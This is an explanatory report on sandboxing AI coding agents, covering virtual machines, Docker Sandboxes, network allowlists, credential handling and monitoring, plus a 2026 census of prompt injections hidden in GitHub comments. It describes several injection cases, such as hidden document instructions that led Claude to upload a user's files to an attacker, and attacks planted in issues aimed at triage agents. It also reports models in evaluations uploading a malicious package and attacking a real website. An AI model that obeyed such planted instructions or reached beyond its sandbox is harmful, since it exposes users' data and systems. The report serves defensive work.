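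gVisor has to imitate Linux, and the imitation isn't perfect. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper that proposes a lighter kind of sandbox, reports that gVisor causes compatibility problems and slowdowns for build tools that depend on subtle details of the kernel. This matters a lot for a coding agent, which spends much of its time building software.

A microVM has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker gains little by taking over that kernel, since agents often already have administrator rights inside the microVM. To reach the host, the attacker has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the program that simulates the hardware. Firecracker, the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service, simulates only a few devices, which leaves fewer places for such flaws.

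*Firecracker*, a 2020 paper, reports that a microVM can start an application in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. It also reports that one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. These figures are for a minimal Linux kernel and don't include the memory the agent's work needs. In a summary of the paper, Lin notes that networking was slower, at about 15 gigabits per second compared with 44 on the host. Few coding tasks would come close to either limit. A bigger problem for developers is that Firecracker runs only on Linux hosts.

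A full virtual machine has the same kind of boundary but simulates a complete computer. QEMU, a program often used for this, had more than 1.4 million lines of code when the Firecracker paper came out, and a flaw in any part the agent can reach might let it escape. Lin gives QEMU's memory overhead as about 131 MB. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, an article from the hosting company Fly.io, puts the overhead of conventional virtual machines at hundreds of megabytes and their start-up time at seconds. But a full virtual machine can run almost anything, including another operating system with its desktop.

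| Boundary | What an attacker has to break | Start-up and memory | Main limitation for coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Fast; no second system to boot | Needs risky privileges to run other containers |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | No virtual machine to boot | Some build tools run slowly or fail |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hypervisor or a few simulated devices | Under 125 ms; under 5 MB | Linux hosts only |
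| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | The hypervisor or many simulated devices | Seconds; 131 MB or more | Heavy to run, especially several at once |

The choice between gVisor and a microVM may matter less than what the developer connects to the sandbox. In Anthropic's experience, gVisor and the hypervisors have been dependable, and the part that failed was a network proxy the company wrote itself.

### Docker Sandboxes, layer by layer

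Docker decided against Firecracker because many developers use macOS or Windows. It wrote its own software to run microVMs, using the hypervisor built into each operating system. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes five layers of protection.

The hypervisor is the main boundary. Each sandbox has its own Linux kernel and can't see the host's processes. The agent can act as administrator inside the sandbox, so it can install packages and change system files without approval. Docker tries to restrict only what the agent can reach from the virtual machine, not what it does to the machine itself.

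The network layer sends the agent's outgoing connections through a proxy on the host, which allows only those that match the user's policy. Sandboxes can't connect directly to one another.

Each sandbox also has a private Docker engine that is not connected to the one on the host. An agent can use it to build and run containers as a developer would. The separate engine solves the problem of running containers inside a container without giving the agent the host's privileges.

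The workspace layer controls how the agent gets the project's files. The developer can share the real project folder, give the agent a private copy, or share nothing.

The last layer keeps the model's API key out of the virtual machine. The coding agent sends its requests with a placeholder, which the proxy on the host replaces with the real key. Login keys for other servers also stay on the host, but if the developer uses an SSH agent, a program that holds these keys, Docker connects the sandbox to it by default. A hijacked coding agent then can't copy the keys but can use them to log in to servers while the sandbox is running. Turning this connection off is safer for developers who don't need it.

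Suppose the agent installs a package with a malicious installation script. The script searches for login keys, but the virtual machine's disk doesn't hold them. It tries to send the project's source code to an unfamiliar address, and the proxy blocks the connection. It looks for the developer's other containers, but the private engine has no record of them. Then it adds a line to the project's build file. If the developer has shared the real folder, this change appears on the host immediately.

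Some features run code outside the virtual machine. Docker warns that local MCP servers run on the host with the host's permissions. A project can also include a file that lists commands to run on the host when the developer sets up a sandbox. Docker shows these commands and asks for approval, so protection again depends on the developer reading the prompt carefully.

### The shared project folder

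Docker shares the current folder with the agent by default when a developer starts it with the standard command. This lets the developer watch the agent's changes appear in their own editor. But the agent can also change a build file, an editor task, a Git hook or the settings of another coding agent, and the developer's next build or commit may run those changes on the host. Cohen and colleagues found the same problem in lighter sandboxes, and a stronger boundary around the agent doesn't solve it.

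Reviewing an agent's changes helps, but some are easy to miss. Git hooks don't appear in Git's usual list of changes, so Docker advises checking them separately. In Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a developer describes using Claude Code to rebuild a blog with 146 posts and more than 6,000 images. The developer checked that the site built correctly and looked right, but didn't review each file and had never opened the folder that contains Git hooks.

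Docker's *clone mode* is safer because the agent can read the original project but can write only to a private copy inside the virtual machine. The developer then fetches the agent's commits and decides which to use. This keeps the agent from planting a Git hook or changing the project's Git settings on the host. The agent can still read everything in the project folder, including a file of passwords that Git has never recorded.

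*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that copies the project into a new microVM, leaving out Git's hidden folder and files that commonly hold credentials. The agent's work comes back as a list of changes, and a separate program on the host accepts or rejects each file. Changes to sensitive files need the user's explicit consent. The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but these used scripted attacks, and Ghosh hasn't yet tested it against a capable agent that is trying to escape.

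No copying method can show that the agent's code is safe to run, so Ghosh's example for GitHub uses three separate jobs. The agent works in the first job, the second has no secrets and runs the agent's code, and the third has permission to change the project but doesn't run any of the project's code. Developers can do something similar on a laptop by running the tests inside the virtual machine instead of on the host.

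A virtual machine gives less protection when it shares more of the host than the project folder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at Accomplish AI showed in July 2026 that Cowork's local virtual machine, which was connected to the Mac's whole disk, did not keep the agent from reaching credentials outside the selected folder. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that only that folder and Claude's settings folder were visible on the host. Anthropic closed the researchers' report without a direct fix, though later versions run in the cloud by default. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disagreed with the security company Armadin in July over whether a weakness counts as a flaw if the attacker must already be able to run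 code on the host.

### Networks, secrets and monitoring

A virtual machine doesn't protect anything the agent can reach over the network. If the agent is allowed to contact a company database, an attacker who hijacks the agent can read or damage the database from inside the machine. A permitted website can also receive stolen data, as GitHub did in Guan's attack on Copilot.

Secrets that the developer copies into the virtual machine are also exposed. This can happen by accident, for instance when someone signs in to a cloud service during a session and the sign-in program saves a key to the machine's disk. The virtual machine can't protect that key from the agent, though it still protects the developer's keys stored outside it.

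Isolation also makes the agent harder to watch. Many companies install security software that monitors the programs on each laptop, but this software can't inspect what happens inside a virtual machine, which it detects only as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Vendor-run machines and separate computers

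A coding agent can also work on the vendor's computers. When a developer starts a task in the web version of Claude Code, the system copies the project from GitHub to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages (InfoQ, 2025). The real GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine. A proxy checks each Git request before attaching the token, for example to make sure the agent sends its work only to the permitted branch.

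Running the agent in the vendor's cloud removes the shared folder, and a flaw in the harness gives an attacker no direct route to the developer's laptop. Anthropic rates the setup effort as "none" for its cloud sessions and "high" for a virtual machine that the developer runs. The vendor receives a copy of the whole project, but a local agent also sends every file it reads to the company that runs the model, so for many teams this isn't a large change.

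OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot also have versions that run in the cloud. Running an agent there protects the developer's laptop, but it doesn't protect whatever the agent can reach from the cloud. In Guan's attack, Copilot leaked secrets even though it wasn't running on the laptop.

Docker offers both local and cloud sandboxes. According to Docker, the cloud sandboxes have no access to the developer's folders, graphics processor or USB devices, and the customer pays for computing time. If the agent starts a website for testing, a local sandbox can make it available only on the developer's computer, while a cloud sandbox gives it a public web address. The cloud version also lacks some of the finer network restrictions, and local network rules don't transfer to it, so a developer who moves work to the cloud has to set up the network limits again.

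Developers can also run agents on a separate physical computer. INNOQ's December 2025 article *I sandboxed my coding agents. You should too* suggests that a laptop used only for agents would probably be the most secure option. The laptop shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the developer's main computer, so an attacker would have to reach the main computer through the network, a shared account or files the developer brings back. If both computers are on the same office network, the laptop can still reach the same internal systems unless someone blocks that access.

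It costs more and is less convenient than a virtual machine, but it suits some work that a Linux microVM can't do. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) gives the example of testing Mac applications, which Linux can't run.

### What to keep after each task

A virtual machine can last for one task or for months. According to Docker's *Architecture*, a local sandbox keeps its installed packages, containers and agent history until the developer deletes it. This saves the agent from setting everything up again, but a malicious program that gets in during one task may still be there during the next. Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* explains that cloud sandboxes expire after one hour by default, but that the service deletes only those it cannot resume later and stops the rest.

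Ghosh's system starts a new microVM for each job. The system files are read-only, and the machine holds any changes to them in memory, so the changes disappear when it shuts down. An attacker could still take whatever the agent could reach during the job, but couldn't leave a program in the machine to run during the next job.

A *snapshot*, a saved copy of a machine's state, can make it less tedious to start each task on a fresh machine. The developer installs the tools, saves a snapshot, lets the agent work, and then restores the snapshot before the next task. Fly.io's article recommends this for running untrusted code, and notes that restoring a Firecracker machine is faster because it has fewer simulated devices to save.

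The snapshot must be taken before the agent reads anything untrusted. Prasakis's own sandbox, SideKernel, starts a new microVM each time but lets the user save its installed packages and settings for later sessions. A user who saves after an attack could carry the attacker's changes into every later sandbox. Snapshots can also hold secrets. Docker warns that credentials saved in files may travel with a sandbox when a developer moves it between a laptop and the cloud.

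Starting a new virtual machine doesn't undo changes to the project either. If the agent changed an instruction file or a hook in a shared folder, the next machine will load the changed version. Teams that want a clean start need to restore both the machine and the project.

### The case for lighter isolation

For very short tasks, starting a virtual machine can take longer than the task itself. *Sandlock* gives the example of an agent that runs a 50-millisecond Python program, and aims to start its own sandbox in under 10 milliseconds using features of the Linux kernel. Even Firecracker's 125-millisecond start would take more than twice as long as running that program. This delay matters mainly for services that start a new machine for each command, since a developer who works with an agent for two hours waits for only one start.

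The developer who rebuilt the blog ran the same build in about 105 seconds on the host and 89 in a Docker sandbox, and attributes the difference to normal variation between runs. One project, tested on one computer for a post on Docker's blog, is weak evidence, but it suggests that a microVM needn't slow down ordinary builds.

Compatibility caused more trouble. The same build reported a failure because one component was designed for smaller blocks of memory than the sandbox used, and finding the cause took 30 minutes. The INNOQ developer's full virtual machine initially couldn't run containers made for Intel processors. The developer estimated that the setup would have taken about half a day without that problem. The machine also had 16 GB of memory, far more than any hypervisor's overhead, because it had to hold a complete development environment.

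Each Docker sandbox uses extra resources for a virtual machine and its own Docker engine, according to Docker's technical documentation. Someone with an older laptop, or several agents working at once, may well notice this. The documentation is more accurate than Docker's marketing, which includes the claim "There is no tradeoff" between isolation and convenience.

The best available evidence on what developers choose is a small survey by Prasakis. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 (38%) were using an isolation environment, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Among the current users, who could name more than one tool, 12 used Docker Sandboxes, 9 used a full virtual machine, 7 used nono (which relies on the operating system's own restrictions) and 2 had a separate computer for agents.

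Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and a third of them worked in security. Isolation is therefore probably less common among developers in general. But the survey may undercount lighter protection. Seven of the 35 people who said they had never used an isolation environment also said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so at least some of those seven probably had a sandbox.

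Among those 35, the most common reason was that they had never considered it (21 people). Eleven didn't know of any good options, nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Better software can't do much to help people who have never thought about the problem, which is a good argument for turning sandboxes on by default.

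Convenience matters more to people who have tried isolation. Six of the seven who had stopped said the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among all 33 current and former users, the most common difficulties were setting up tools and accounts again (8 people), network connections (8) and sharing files with the host (7). Only four complained about speed. Some of this inconvenience comes from the protection itself, since a sandbox protects the developer's files and logins by keeping them out of the agent's reach.

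A built-in sandbox is a reasonable choice for someone who works on their own code, keeps the network restricted and would otherwise use no isolation. It's a poor choice for opening a stranger's project or leaving an agent unattended with permission prompts turned off. In those cases, spending half a day setting up a virtual machine is little work compared with replacing every key stored on a laptop.

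## 2026: restricted networks, credentials and remote access

A virtual machine keeps an attacker's code away from the files on a laptop, but the code can still use the virtual machine's network connection and any credentials inside it. An attacker may also be able to connect to the machine from outside. Developers can limit the damage by restricting which addresses the machine may contact, keeping valuable credentials off it and blocking incoming connections.

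NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists limits on outbound network connections first among the controls that the company's red team (a group that tests systems by attacking them) considers mandatory. With these limits in place, an attacker who can already run code usually needs another flaw to send files out or open a connection for typing commands remotely.

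### Blocking everything that isn't on a list

*Egress* is traffic that leaves a machine or network. An *egress allowlist* names the outside addresses that an isolated program may contact, and the network blocks the rest. A list of forbidden addresses would be much weaker, because an attacker can set up a new address in minutes.

Suppose an agent in a virtual machine installs a package. On a well-restricted network, the download goes like this:

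1. The installer looks up the registry's name to find its numeric address. A name server that the team controls answers only for names on the allowlist.
2. The installer connects to a proxy outside the virtual machine, because a firewall blocks every other route.
3. The proxy compares the requested name with the allowlist.
4. The proxy checks that the name leads to a public address and not, for example, to a machine on the office network.
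5. The proxy makes the connection and records it. If a check fails, the proxy refuses the connection or asks a person.

Name lookups need filtering because they can carry data. A program can put stolen text into the name it looks up, and the query may reach a server the attacker runs. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted name servers. Those servers should also refuse names that aren't on the allowlist, because data can still get out if they forward every query. In Docker's local sandboxes, the name server enforces the same policy as the proxy. By default, Docker also blocks the main kinds of traffic that bypass the proxy.

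The check for public addresses protects internal systems. It matters especially in the cloud, where a virtual machine can often get its settings and temporary credentials from a special local address. An attacker's code that reaches this address may gain all the machine's cloud permissions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's network filter blocks such addresses by default, along with private networks and the user's own computer, even when a name on the allowlist resolves to one of them.

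OpenAI warns that this check can fail because a hostile name server can return a harmless address when Codex checks the name and a different one when the connection starts. It advises people who face this risk to also enforce the limits at a lower level of the network. A firewall can do this because it checks the numeric address of each connection, whatever the name server returned.

Some tools ask the user about addresses that aren't on the list. In Claude Code's sandbox, the user can allow an address once or permanently. NVIDIA argues that tools should never save approvals, because an attacker could later exploit a permission the user gave for a good reason. But asking every time would bring back approval fatigue. A short list that covers ordinary work, with everything else blocked, seems better. NVIDIA also recommends such lists, together with company-wide blocks that users can't override.

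Blocking the network completely is safer than any list, but Zhu and colleagues found that it also stops legitimate work that needs the network. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice that includes a four-level scale for network restrictions, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The lowest level is unrestricted access, and the highest is no outside network, with the model running locally. Most coding agents can't reach the highest level because they depend on a model that runs on the vendor's servers.

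Teams should also test their network restrictions by trying to connect out from inside the isolated environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

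### When a permitted address leaks data

An allowlist limits which sites an agent can send data to, but not who can read it there. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so an agent that can send data to GitHub may be able to send it to an attacker. The same is true of any permitted site that accepts uploads or comments from the public. Guan's attack on Copilot got around an allowlist this way.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation warned in May 2026 that allowing a broad address such as GitHub's could let data out of Claude Code's sandbox. It also described a weakness in the built-in proxy, which allows or blocks traffic based on the site name a program requests, without decrypting the traffic. Code in the sandbox may therefore be able to request a permitted site but reach a different one. Companies can install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but they have to protect that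 proxy because it can read everything the agent sends, including passwords.

A proxy built for a particular service can set narrower limits than an allowlist. It might let an agent download packages but not publish them, or send code to one repository but no other. The NCSC suggests using such proxies where an allowlist gives too little control, and says they can require manual approval for anything outside the agreed limits. But someone has to write and maintain rules for each service.

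### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic learned how much a permitted address can allow from a failure in one of its own products. In May 2026, it described how it isolates Claude in three products, with different arrangements for different users:

- On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and has no access to the user's disk.
- Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, and Anthropic relies partly on the developer to judge commands.
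- Cowork is for office workers, who may not understand a shell command. Anthropic therefore put Claude in a virtual machine, so that users wouldn't have to make such judgements.

Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, because Cowork can't work without it. An outsider reported that this could leak files. A malicious document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the allowlist. Anthropic said that the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

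Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing an address also allows everything the service there can do. Reviewing an allowlist this way is more useful than asking whether each site is reputable. Anthropic's own service was as reputable as any on Cowork's list, but anyone with an account could use it to receive files.

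Anthropic fixed the leak by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the token for that machine's session, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't do these checks on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program.

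This location may be a weakness, since code that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. Docker's proxy runs on the host, so such code would have to escape the virtual machine to reach it.

In Anthropic's February phishing exercise, a pasted prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials. Anthropic says only limits on file and network access would have stopped this. When staff shared the prompt on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack too. The team added distinctive text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

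Permitted folders can cause similar problems. A folder may contain a link to a file elsewhere on the disk, so the software has to check where the link leads before allowing access. If it checks only the link's location, the agent can reach files that the user never meant to share.

### Separate networks and cloud accounts

A *network segment* is a part of a network that a firewall separates from the rest. Without this separation, an attacker who takes over an agent's machine may then attack a database or build server on the same network, which is called *lateral movement*.

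A virtual machine on an office laptop often reaches the network through the laptop, so internal systems may treat its traffic as the developer's. The team has to block the virtual machine's access to those systems separately.

In the cloud, a team can put its agents on a virtual network with no route to the company's other networks. Running the agents in a separate cloud account adds protection, because permissions in one account don't normally apply in another. An attacker who steals the cloud credentials of an agent's machine might run up a bill or delete other agents' work, but can't use those credentials to take over production systems in a different account unless someone has linked the two accounts.

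Government agencies also recommend segmentation in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May.

The guidance includes an invented example in which a company's customer-support agent uses a scheduling tool from another supplier. An attacker takes over the tool and uses the agent's permissions, which the system checked only at start-up. Because the company hasn't separated its agents properly, the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

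The NCSC's advice of 20 August also recommends separating the machines that run agents from their supporting systems and the service that runs the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If the proxy and logs are on other machines, a hijacked agent can't easily change its limits or erase the record of what it did. For the same reason, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise placing agents where they can't write to logs.

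### Credentials that stay outside the machine

Even an isolated coding agent needs credentials to contact its model, and usually to fetch and send code. When a proxy outside the virtual machine adds the key to the agent's requests, as in Docker's sandboxes and the web version of Claude Code, an attacker who hijacks the agent can't copy the key. But they can still misuse it through the proxy while the session lasts, so the proxy also has to limit which requests it allows.

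NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires. Ideally, a separate program called a *credential broker* supplies short-lived tokens when the agent needs them. ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise recommend credentials that expire when a job finishes.

The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, distinct from any person's. A team can then block a hijacked agent without locking out the developer, and can tell from the logs which of them took an action. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives each session its own token with fewer permissions. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own access.

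Limiting a token to one repository is especially useful for coding agents. GitHub can issue tokens that work for a single repository, permit only certain actions and expire after an hour. In GitLost, a token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent from fetching the private file.

This limit would have helped less in Clinejection, where the issue-sorting job shared a cache with a publishing job in the same repository. A short token lifetime might have helped, because someone used the stolen npm token about two weeks after the first signs of an attack on Cline's cache, long after a one-hour token would have expired. An attacker who was ready to publish immediately could still have used it, so expiry mainly protects against thefts that go unnoticed for a while.

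During setup, Codex's cloud version can use the network and the project's secrets to install dependencies. It then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. This protects the secrets from prompt injection, but a malicious package that runs its installation script during setup may have access to both the secrets and the network. Teams should therefore give the setup phase as few secrets as possible.

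### Control panels open to the internet

People often want to use an agent remotely, for instance to check on a long task from home, so some put its control panel on the public internet. This is dangerous because anyone who gets into the panel can tell the agent to run commands, without needing a malicious project or a prompt injection.

This happened on a large scale with OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that connects to services such as email and calendars and can also run commands. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 installations visible to its scans on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.

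Most of these panels still required an access token, so a stranger could find them but not necessarily use them. But according to Tenable, researchers found some panels that had no password, and they found a flaw that let outsiders bypass the login.

The security company SecurityScorecard also scanned for OpenClaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that the company had found exposed control panels at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries and had flagged 12,812 installations as vulnerable to remote code execution. That is 45% of the addresses, but the article gives the vulnerable share as 63% of observed deployments, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The company may have divided by different totals, so the count of vulnerable installations is more useful than the percentages, though it doesn't measure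 how many of them attackers had entered.

SecurityScorecard's total soon passed 40,000, which the company attributed to OpenClaw's growing popularity. Techzine suggests that at least some of the increase may reflect a better search method. A search by page title had found 24,034 installations, while a later search by the site's icon found 40,214, of which 23,505 showed an active control panel.

The two companies disagree about why so many panels were exposed. Censys says OpenClaw accepted connections only from the user's own computer by default, so people must have changed the setting. SecurityScorecard says it accepted connections from any network by default. They may have looked at different versions or installation methods. A firewall that blocks incoming connections would have protected users even if they didn't know which default they had.

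The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page steal the user's access token and take control of OpenClaw, even if its panel accepted connections only from the user's own computer. The page could reach the panel through the user's browser, which ran on the same computer. One click on a link could lead to control of the whole computer, because an attacker who controlled OpenClaw could turn off confirmations and leave the sandbox (MITRE, 2026). OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before it became public on 3 February.

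### Safer remote access

An agent's machine shouldn't expose any open *ports*, the numbered entry points through which programs accept connections, to the public internet. Its users can connect through a *VPN* (virtual private network), which is encrypted and runs over the internet, or through an *SSH gateway*, a separate machine they must log in to before they can reach the agent's machine. OpenClaw's documentation recommended a related method, an encrypted SSH tunnel to the agent's machine.

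With either arrangement, a stranger has to get past a well-tested login before reaching the agent's control panel, which is usually much newer software. But the gateway shouldn't give the agent a route back into the office network. The firewall can let a developer connect to the agent's machine while blocking connections that start from that machine.

Webhooks complicate this, because a service such as GitHub needs somewhere to send its messages. A team can run a small receiver on a separate machine:

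1. The receiver accepts a message, verifies its signature and checks whether the person behind the event may start the agent.
2. It adds a short entry to a queue, perhaps just the repository's name and the issue's number.
3. The agent's machine regularly checks the queue for new work. This is an outgoing connection, so the machine needs no public port.

The receiver has no model and can't run the project's code. Its only secrets are the key for verifying signatures and any credential it needs to write to the queue. An attacker who broke into it could create false jobs, but wouldn't immediately control the machine where the agent works. If a delay of a minute or two doesn't matter, the agent's machine can check GitHub for new issues directly, and the team doesn't need a receiver.

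None of this prevents prompt injection, because the agent still reads the issue and may also fetch a hostile page by itself. MITRE describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which instructions hidden in a web page manipulated OpenClaw. Closing the machine's ports wouldn't have stopped that attack.

### Monitoring and stopping an agent

The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the boundaries around them. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models compromised a hardened test network in every completed run. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

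The NCSC recommends monitoring agents as a company would monitor its users, by recording their actions, proxy requests and network traffic. It suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people can intervene. It also says organisations should always be able to stop an agent immediately, which may mean cutting off its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending the program.

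If an agent suddenly tries to contact dozens of forbidden addresses, the proxy's logs will make this obvious. But Anthropic points out that when a hijacked agent sends data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Someone would have to inspect the request's contents to recognise the theft.

ASD's ACSC and its partners go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few software companies will follow this strictly, since coding agents already write and review code for important products. The agencies also recommend managing agents within existing security frameworks, and much of their other advice is ordinary network security. This advice is easier to adopt because many companies already have the firewalls, separate accounts and monitoring staff it calls for.

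### One malicious project in four set-ups

Suppose the web agency from the earlier example asks an agent to install an old site's dependencies, and one package has a malicious installation script. The script looks for keys, tries to send out any it finds, searches for other machines and tries to leave something behind.

In the first set-up, the agent runs on an ordinary laptop without isolation. This is common. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers let agents run with automatic approval and the developer's full permissions. The second set-up is a local sandbox that can read most of the disk but contact only a few permitted addresses. The third is a virtual machine with a copy of the site, a GitHub token and unrestricted internet access. In the fourth, the agent works on a copy of the site in a disposable machine on its own network segment, and a proxy outside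 the machine adds any credentials the agent needs.

| Set-up | What the script can read | Where it can send data | Other systems it can reach | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | Other clients' projects, login keys, cloud credentials | Anywhere | The office network | Programs that start with the laptop; changes to any project |
| Local sandbox | Most of the same files | Permitted addresses, some of which may leak | Only permitted addresses | Changes to this site's files, which may later run outside the sandbox |
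| Virtual machine with open internet | This site and the GitHub token | Anywhere | The office network, unless someone blocks it, and whatever the token allows | Programs in the virtual machine; changes to the site |
| Disposable machine on a restricted segment, without secrets | This site | Permitted addresses, with limits on what it can do there | Only permitted services | Changes to the site, if someone accepts them |

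In the sandbox, the script can read the developer's keys but may have nowhere to send them, so it is especially important which destinations the allowlist permits. The script can't find those keys in an open virtual machine, but it can send data anywhere. The greater concern there is which secrets and internal systems the machine can reach.

The comparison also depends on how the attack starts. If the site had a malicious Git setting or hook that the harness ran outside the sandbox, the second set-up would protect no better than the first. The two separate machines would still confine the attacker's code, because the harness runs inside them.

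Even in the last set-up, the script can damage the copy of the site, use the model at the agency's expense and put something harmful into the agent's work. The agency still has to review the changes before it publishes them or runs them on a laptop.

A freelancer is unlikely to build a separate network for this, but could get much of the same protection from a virtual machine with a short allowlist, no access to the local network and a token for one repository. If the script ran there, the freelancer would have to delete the machine, replace one token and check one client's site.

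## June to November 2026: how often attacks occur and how often they succeed

How much isolation is worthwhile depends partly on how often attackers target coding agents and how often they succeed. The disclosures of 2025 and 2026 don't show either rate, because researchers publish the attacks that work. Two studies from the second half of 2026 give better numbers. One searched GitHub for real attacks, and the other ran coding agents on projects that contained malicious code.

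### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for *HTML comments*, which are notes in the source text that don't appear on the page. Most are harmless. For example, a bug-report form might use one to remind people to describe only one problem per report. But if an HTML comment contains an attack, a maintainer who reads the issue on the website won't see it, while the project's agent normally receives it in full.

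The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million. They added about 47.6 million items, including comments, from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, going back to August 2025. They then narrowed down the total of 142.7 million in four steps:

1. Software found hidden text in 4.9 million items, after discarding the markers that well-known bots leave.
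2. A fast language model flagged 34,448 of these as possibly aimed at an AI agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141.
3. The researchers removed 7,890 items whose hidden text came entirely from the project's own forms, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request.
4. They checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but in the last step, a manual check, reviewers found that only 32 of those were. They also found 11 attacks that the model had put in another category. Without the manual check, the study would have reported more than 20 times as many attacks. Searching for typical attack phrases worked no better. In a one-month trial, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing for prompt injection.

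| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping other people's agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Most of this text is therefore benign. In one project, an agent that starts a job posts a hidden claim to that job so that the other agents don't work on it. Another project's form includes an instruction for contributors' agents not to edit a section that a person must fill in.

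The rate of hidden text meant for agents more than doubled in four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 items per million new issues and pull requests. Most of the growth came from projects that coordinate their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, with no clear trend.

Attackers may still be able to exploit the legitimate uses of these markers, because anyone who can comment can type the same ones. In 10 projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attack that copied a project's real markers, and they didn't test whether the agents and scripts that act on these markers check who wrote them.

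### What the attackers wanted

In 19 of the 43 attacks, the attacker wanted the agent's secrets. One of these attacks was an issue filed in Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026. It looked like an ordinary bug report about keys with special characters, but it contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues. The instructions were to copy the job's GitHub token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

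In another 16 attacks, the attacker wanted the agent to do them a favour. One account made eleven of these attacks by posting the same issue in eleven of its own projects. Any agent that came to fix the issue first had to give the account's projects stars, GitHub's public mark of approval. In a small game project, a user's feature request included a secret award of a million points for that user.

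In the other eight attacks, the attacker tried to control an agent's verdict. An issue in a Microsoft project contained a fake note to the agent that screens new issues. The note claimed that somebody had already reviewed the issue, and it told the agent to let the issue through.

Many attackers had prepared carefully. More than half of the attacks (24) addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, usually one that sorted issues. Nine used the real names of the agent's tools or output fields, which the attackers must have found in the project's workflow files.

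Some of the people behind these attacks were probably researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use to confirm that an attack has worked, and several targeted projects with public bug-bounty programmes. Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 tests that were clearly harmless but counted these six, because such services can receive real secrets too. This is a fair way to measure what agents are exposed to, but the total of 43 may include attacks that were not crimes.

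On 10 November, the hidden text from 34 of the 43 attacks was still online, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read that text.

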